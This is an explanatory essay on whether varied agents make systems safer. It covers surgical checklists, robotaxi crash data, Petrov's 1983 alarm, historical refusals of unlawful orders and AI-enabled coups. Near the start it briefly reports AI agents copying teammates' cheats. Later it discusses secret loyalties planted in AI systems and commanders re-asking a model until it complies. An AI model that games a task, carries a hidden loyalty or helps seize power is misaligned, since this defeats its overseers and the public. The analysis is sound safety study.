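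To test the idea, researchers prompted AI systems to take on different roles, such as one that puts human welfare or the environment first, and tried to push them towards extreme positions with provocative ethical questions. Commercial models like GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push, which the researchers concluded would also make them hard to correct if they were already wrong. Open-source models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views, which the researchers saw as a strength.

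Vaid's results make that last step doubtful. If other agents can talk a model out of a mistake, they can probably talk it into one too. The agents that copied their teammates' cheats were easy to influence, and the one model that didn't copy them was not. Openness to influence helps when the better-informed agents stand firm, as in the example with guesses of 100, 160 and 160, but having many competing systems doesn't ensure that they will.

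The proof, if it holds, shows that nobody can guarantee perfect behaviour in every case. It doesn't show that a mixture of imperfect systems is safer than one carefully tested system, which the proposal also needs. Which is safer depends on how much power each system has and whether the others notice harm in time. Among simulated traders, a mixture of six models produced more bubbles than four of those models did on their own.

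Varied goals can also be dangerous in themselves. Ten inspectors who all want a bridge to stand but look for cracks in different ways are a better safeguard than ten who disagree about whether it should stand. Most of the benefits of variety in juries, crowds and panels come from members who share an aim but make different mistakes. The King's proposal goes further by recommending different values. That may be wise where people disagree about what is right, but the evidence for it comes from conversations about ethics, not from systems that control something.

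## Following procedures and refusing them

Ten inspectors who look for cracks in different ways protect a bridge only if each of them looks. Much of the variety in workplaces comes from people leaving out steps they all agree are necessary, and in an operating theatre a forgotten step can kill a patient. Written procedures are meant to remove this kind of variety, and some of the best evidence that removing it saves lives comes from surgery.

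### A checklist for surgical teams

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London and Ifakara, Tanzania. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm who the patient is, where to cut and whether the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. They introduce themselves by name and role, and at the end they count the sponges and needles.

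Teams carried out all six basic safety steps for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. The share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 56% to 83%.

Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and Ontario began requiring its hospitals to publish how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist.

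| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Ontario's small fall in deaths could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. But the study was large enough to detect a fall as big as the one in the eight hospitals, where deaths fell by nearly half.

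Ontario probably had less to gain. Its death rate was already less than half that of the eight hospitals, and 61% of its procedures didn't need an overnight stay. In the first study, too, deaths fell only modestly at the four hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. At the four in poorer countries, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. At one of these, teams gave antibiotics properly to 30% of the patients who needed them before the checklist and 96% with it, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

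Ontario's teams may also have ticked off checks they hadn't done. The province didn't require any team training, and hospitals measured their own compliance, reporting 98% or more. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, thought such figures unlikely. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams completed the whole checklist in only 39% of operations. Patients there did better only when the team had completed it, but teams may skip steps in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

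The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and the staff knew that researchers were studying them, which can make people work more carefully (the *Hawthorne effect*). One hospital carried out all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork or extra effort during the study could explain the fall.

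A randomised trial addresses some of these doubts. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to surgical units at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, using the units still waiting as a comparison. Complications fell from about 20% to about 12%. A review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, suggests that results elsewhere are mixed.

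The checklist probably saves lives where teams used to miss steps often and now actually use it. It mostly removes within-person variability and leaves the surgeon's judgement alone. By making everyone speak, it may even bring out useful differences, because a nurse who has introduced herself may find it easier to say that the surgeon is about to operate on the wrong knee.

### Robotaxis and ordinary crashes

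A robotaxi company goes much further than a hospital with a checklist, because it replaces the drivers. The latest peer-reviewed comparison of robotaxis with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and was written by Waymo staff. The largest reduction compared with human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

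The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has since made an independent comparison of robotaxis and human drivers. The main difficulty is that robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped bumper, while people often don't report real crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the companies' reports for 2021–2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 159 of the 736 crashes met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

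Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles. That was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. For crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate was 0.28, compared with 1.49 for human drivers. The advantage was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%. In Austin the two rates were about the same, but Waymo had only two such crashes there.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement of short and partly censored reports. It covers only Waymo, because no other company publishes its mileage, and leaves out motorways, where the driverless cars didn't yet operate. Nearly half of the crashed Waymos were empty, which partly explains the low injury rate. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the federal data also aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

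The average human crash rate also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. If 95% of miles came from careful drivers with 2 crashes per million miles, and 5% came from drivers with 43, the average would be about 4.05, close to the measured figure, and the dangerous minority would cause more than half of the crashes. Nobody has measured the real split, but much of the variety that robotaxis remove is probably of this kind, which does not make anyone safer.

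### Many small crashes or one large failure

Crash rates per mile say little about the risk that a whole fleet fails at once. An expected-harm calculation can put the two on the same scale. Let M be the miles a fleet drives in a year, h and a the rates of serious crashes for humans and for the automated cars, p the yearly chance of a fleet-wide failure, and D the number of serious crashes it would cause. The fleet does less harm than human drivers if

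p × D < M × (h − a)

Waymo publishes figures for h and a. Over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles. The company estimates a rate of 0.21 for human drivers on similar streets. At those rates, a fleet of 20,000 cars driving a billion miles a year would have about 10 serious crashes, compared with 210 for human drivers, so it would prevent 200 a year.

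If a faulty update or a hacker caused a fleet-wide failure once every ten years on average, each failure would have to cause 2,000 serious crashes to cancel that benefit, or about one car in ten crashing badly at about the same time. The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan came nowhere near that, though a fault that made cars accelerate would be far more dangerous than one that made them stop.

The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If the fleet were only 20% safer than people, it would prevent 42 serious crashes a year, so a single failure that caused 420 would cancel ten years of benefit. A large disaster may also be worse than the same number of separate crashes, because hospitals can't treat 2,000 badly injured people in one evening. If each crash in a mass failure counts as three separate crashes, the break-even point at Waymo's rates falls from 2,000 to about 670.

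The least certain number is p. If an event hasn't happened in n years, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n a year. Waymo has offered public driverless rides since 2020, and six years without a mass-casualty failure rule out only rates above about one every two years. Even at that rate, each failure would have to cause 400 serious crashes to cancel the benefit. On present evidence, replacing the drivers looks like the safer choice, but everyday statistics don't show how likely or how bad the rare failure would be.

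The calculation also leaves out harm that isn't a crash, such as the late ambulance in San Francisco. And it can come out in favour of people where a single failure could be enormous. If D is a nuclear war, a system that makes fewer everyday mistakes is still the worse choice unless p is tiny.

### The 1983 missile alarm

People who defend human discretion often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov judged the alarm to be false, and no missiles came. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered it. He later explained that a real attack would have used far more than five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar showed nothing.

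Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States*, a short entry by a nuclear-risk non-profit, states that he decided not to report the alarm to his superiors. In other accounts, he telephoned them and reported a false alarm. If so, he may not have departed far from procedure, since assessing the signal was part of his job.

Historians also dispute how much depended on Petrov. On his website, Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), the researcher Pavel Podvig doubts the popular story that Petrov single-handedly averted a nuclear war. The decision to launch belonged to people above Petrov, who could also have doubted a warning of five missiles.

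Petrov said in interviews that his colleagues on other shifts were career soldiers who would have passed the alarm on, while he had trained as an engineer. If he was right, behavioural diversity affected the outcome, but we have only his word for what the others would have done.

The story is famous because it ended well, so it is poor evidence for trusting people who override instruments. On 7 December 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft. Kermit Tyler, the officer who took the call, was expecting American bombers and told them not to worry about it. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. Like the officer in the famous story, Tyler had sensible reasons for discounting the warning, but he was wrong.

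To judge whether discretion helps, we would need to count every time somebody overrode a warning, including unrecorded cases. Most warnings of a nuclear attack are false, so an officer who dismissed all of them without thinking would have as good a record as Petrov until a real attack came. The surgical studies avoid this problem because they count every patient, but nobody can run such a study on nuclear alarms. Petrov's case shows that individual judgement can matter, but not how often it does more good than harm.

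### Orders that need many people

The political version of the argument depends more on many people than on one officer. Somebody who wants to seize power unlawfully needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to issue documents and technicians to keep the electricity on. These people differ in whether they will obey, and a plotter can't be sure in advance who will refuse.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust, or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself. In each case, a few people could do what once required thousands to cooperate.

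Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* that doesn't require anyone to plot. Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service, which gives rulers a reason to look after them. If AI does more of that work, the reason weakens, even if each replacement is sensible by itself.

The need for many people to carry out an order and the differences in whether they obey are separate protections. Suppose an order needs 50 officers and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. If nobody can be replaced, the chance that all 50 obey is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if the commander can choose from 500 officers, about 450 will obey, nine times as many as the order needs. The officers are equally varied in both cases, but in the second their variety doesn't stop the order.

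### When people refused and when they obeyed

In March 1920, troops occupied Berlin and declared the right-wing politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank refused him money and workers went on a general strike. The coup collapsed within a week.

That supports the claim that power needs cooperation, but it isn't a clear case of variety. The strike worked because millions of people did the same thing at once, after the government and the unions had called for it. Refusal also helped the rebels, since most of the army's commanders had declined to defend the elected government against them.

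Scattered refusals often fail. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and the 38th took part in the crackdown under other officers.

In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion of about 500 men told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, in occupied Poland. He offered to excuse men who didn't feel able to do it, and about a dozen stepped forward. The historian Christopher Browning estimates in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to the shooting eventually avoided it, but the others killed about 1,500 people that day.

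The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s suggest that people are more likely to refuse orders when they see others refuse. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest level. When two other supposed volunteers, both working for Milgram, refused in front of them, only 4 of 40 went that far. Critics doubt that all the volunteers believed the shocks were real, but the gap between the two versions is large.

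So people's refusals are correlated, and in this case the correlation can make a group safer, because one visible refusal can set off others, as an early warning did among the AI agents that saw a teammate cheat. Leaders who expect refusals to spread keep their units apart and remove the first person who objects.

In another version, the volunteer did a secondary task while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. This is worrying for a partly automated government, because if an AI system carries out the final act, the remaining officials are all doing secondary tasks and may find it easier to go along.

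### Building machines that refuse

Developers can respond by training AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend this, along with audits for hidden loyalties. The AI company Anthropic has published a constitution that instructs its Claude models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. The company gives the same reason, that such seizures have historically needed many people's cooperation.

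Uniform refusal could protect people far better than human variety did. A commander can't threaten a machine's family or career, and he can't find willing ones among 500 identical copies that all refuse. If every man at Józefów had refused, the battalion could not have carried out the shooting.

Identical copies also comply together, which is a weakness. Suppose a model refuses an unlawful order 90% of the time, and all its copies respond alike. The order then succeeds 10% of the time, far less often than with 500 replaceable officers but 20 times as often as with 50 irreplaceable ones. If the model's answer varies from one attempt to the next, the commander can ask again. After 20 independent attempts, the chance that the model has agreed at least once is 88%. A real system could record earlier refusals, but someone would have to build it to do so.

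Control over the model matters even more. A leader who wants obedient soldiers has to persuade or replace thousands of people, but one who controls an AI system's training needs only the few engineers who can change it. A leader who can't change the system might switch to one without the safeguard.

Unlawful orders are also hard to define in advance. A ruler may change the law first, or give a series of orders that each look routine. Petrov had to decide whether a signal was real, which wasn't a question of law. A system in which people refuse too readily would also be dangerous. In 1920, for example, Germany's generals wouldn't defend its elected government.

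These problems don't rule out the reply, but they mean the safeguard would depend on the people who can change or replace the system. A government could require several bodies that don't answer to the same person, such as a court, a parliamentary committee and the armed forces, to approve any change to the rules of a military AI system. It could also buy from more than one developer, so that one compromised model wouldn't control everything. Far fewer people would be able to refuse than in an army, so it would matter much more that a leader couldn't dismiss them.
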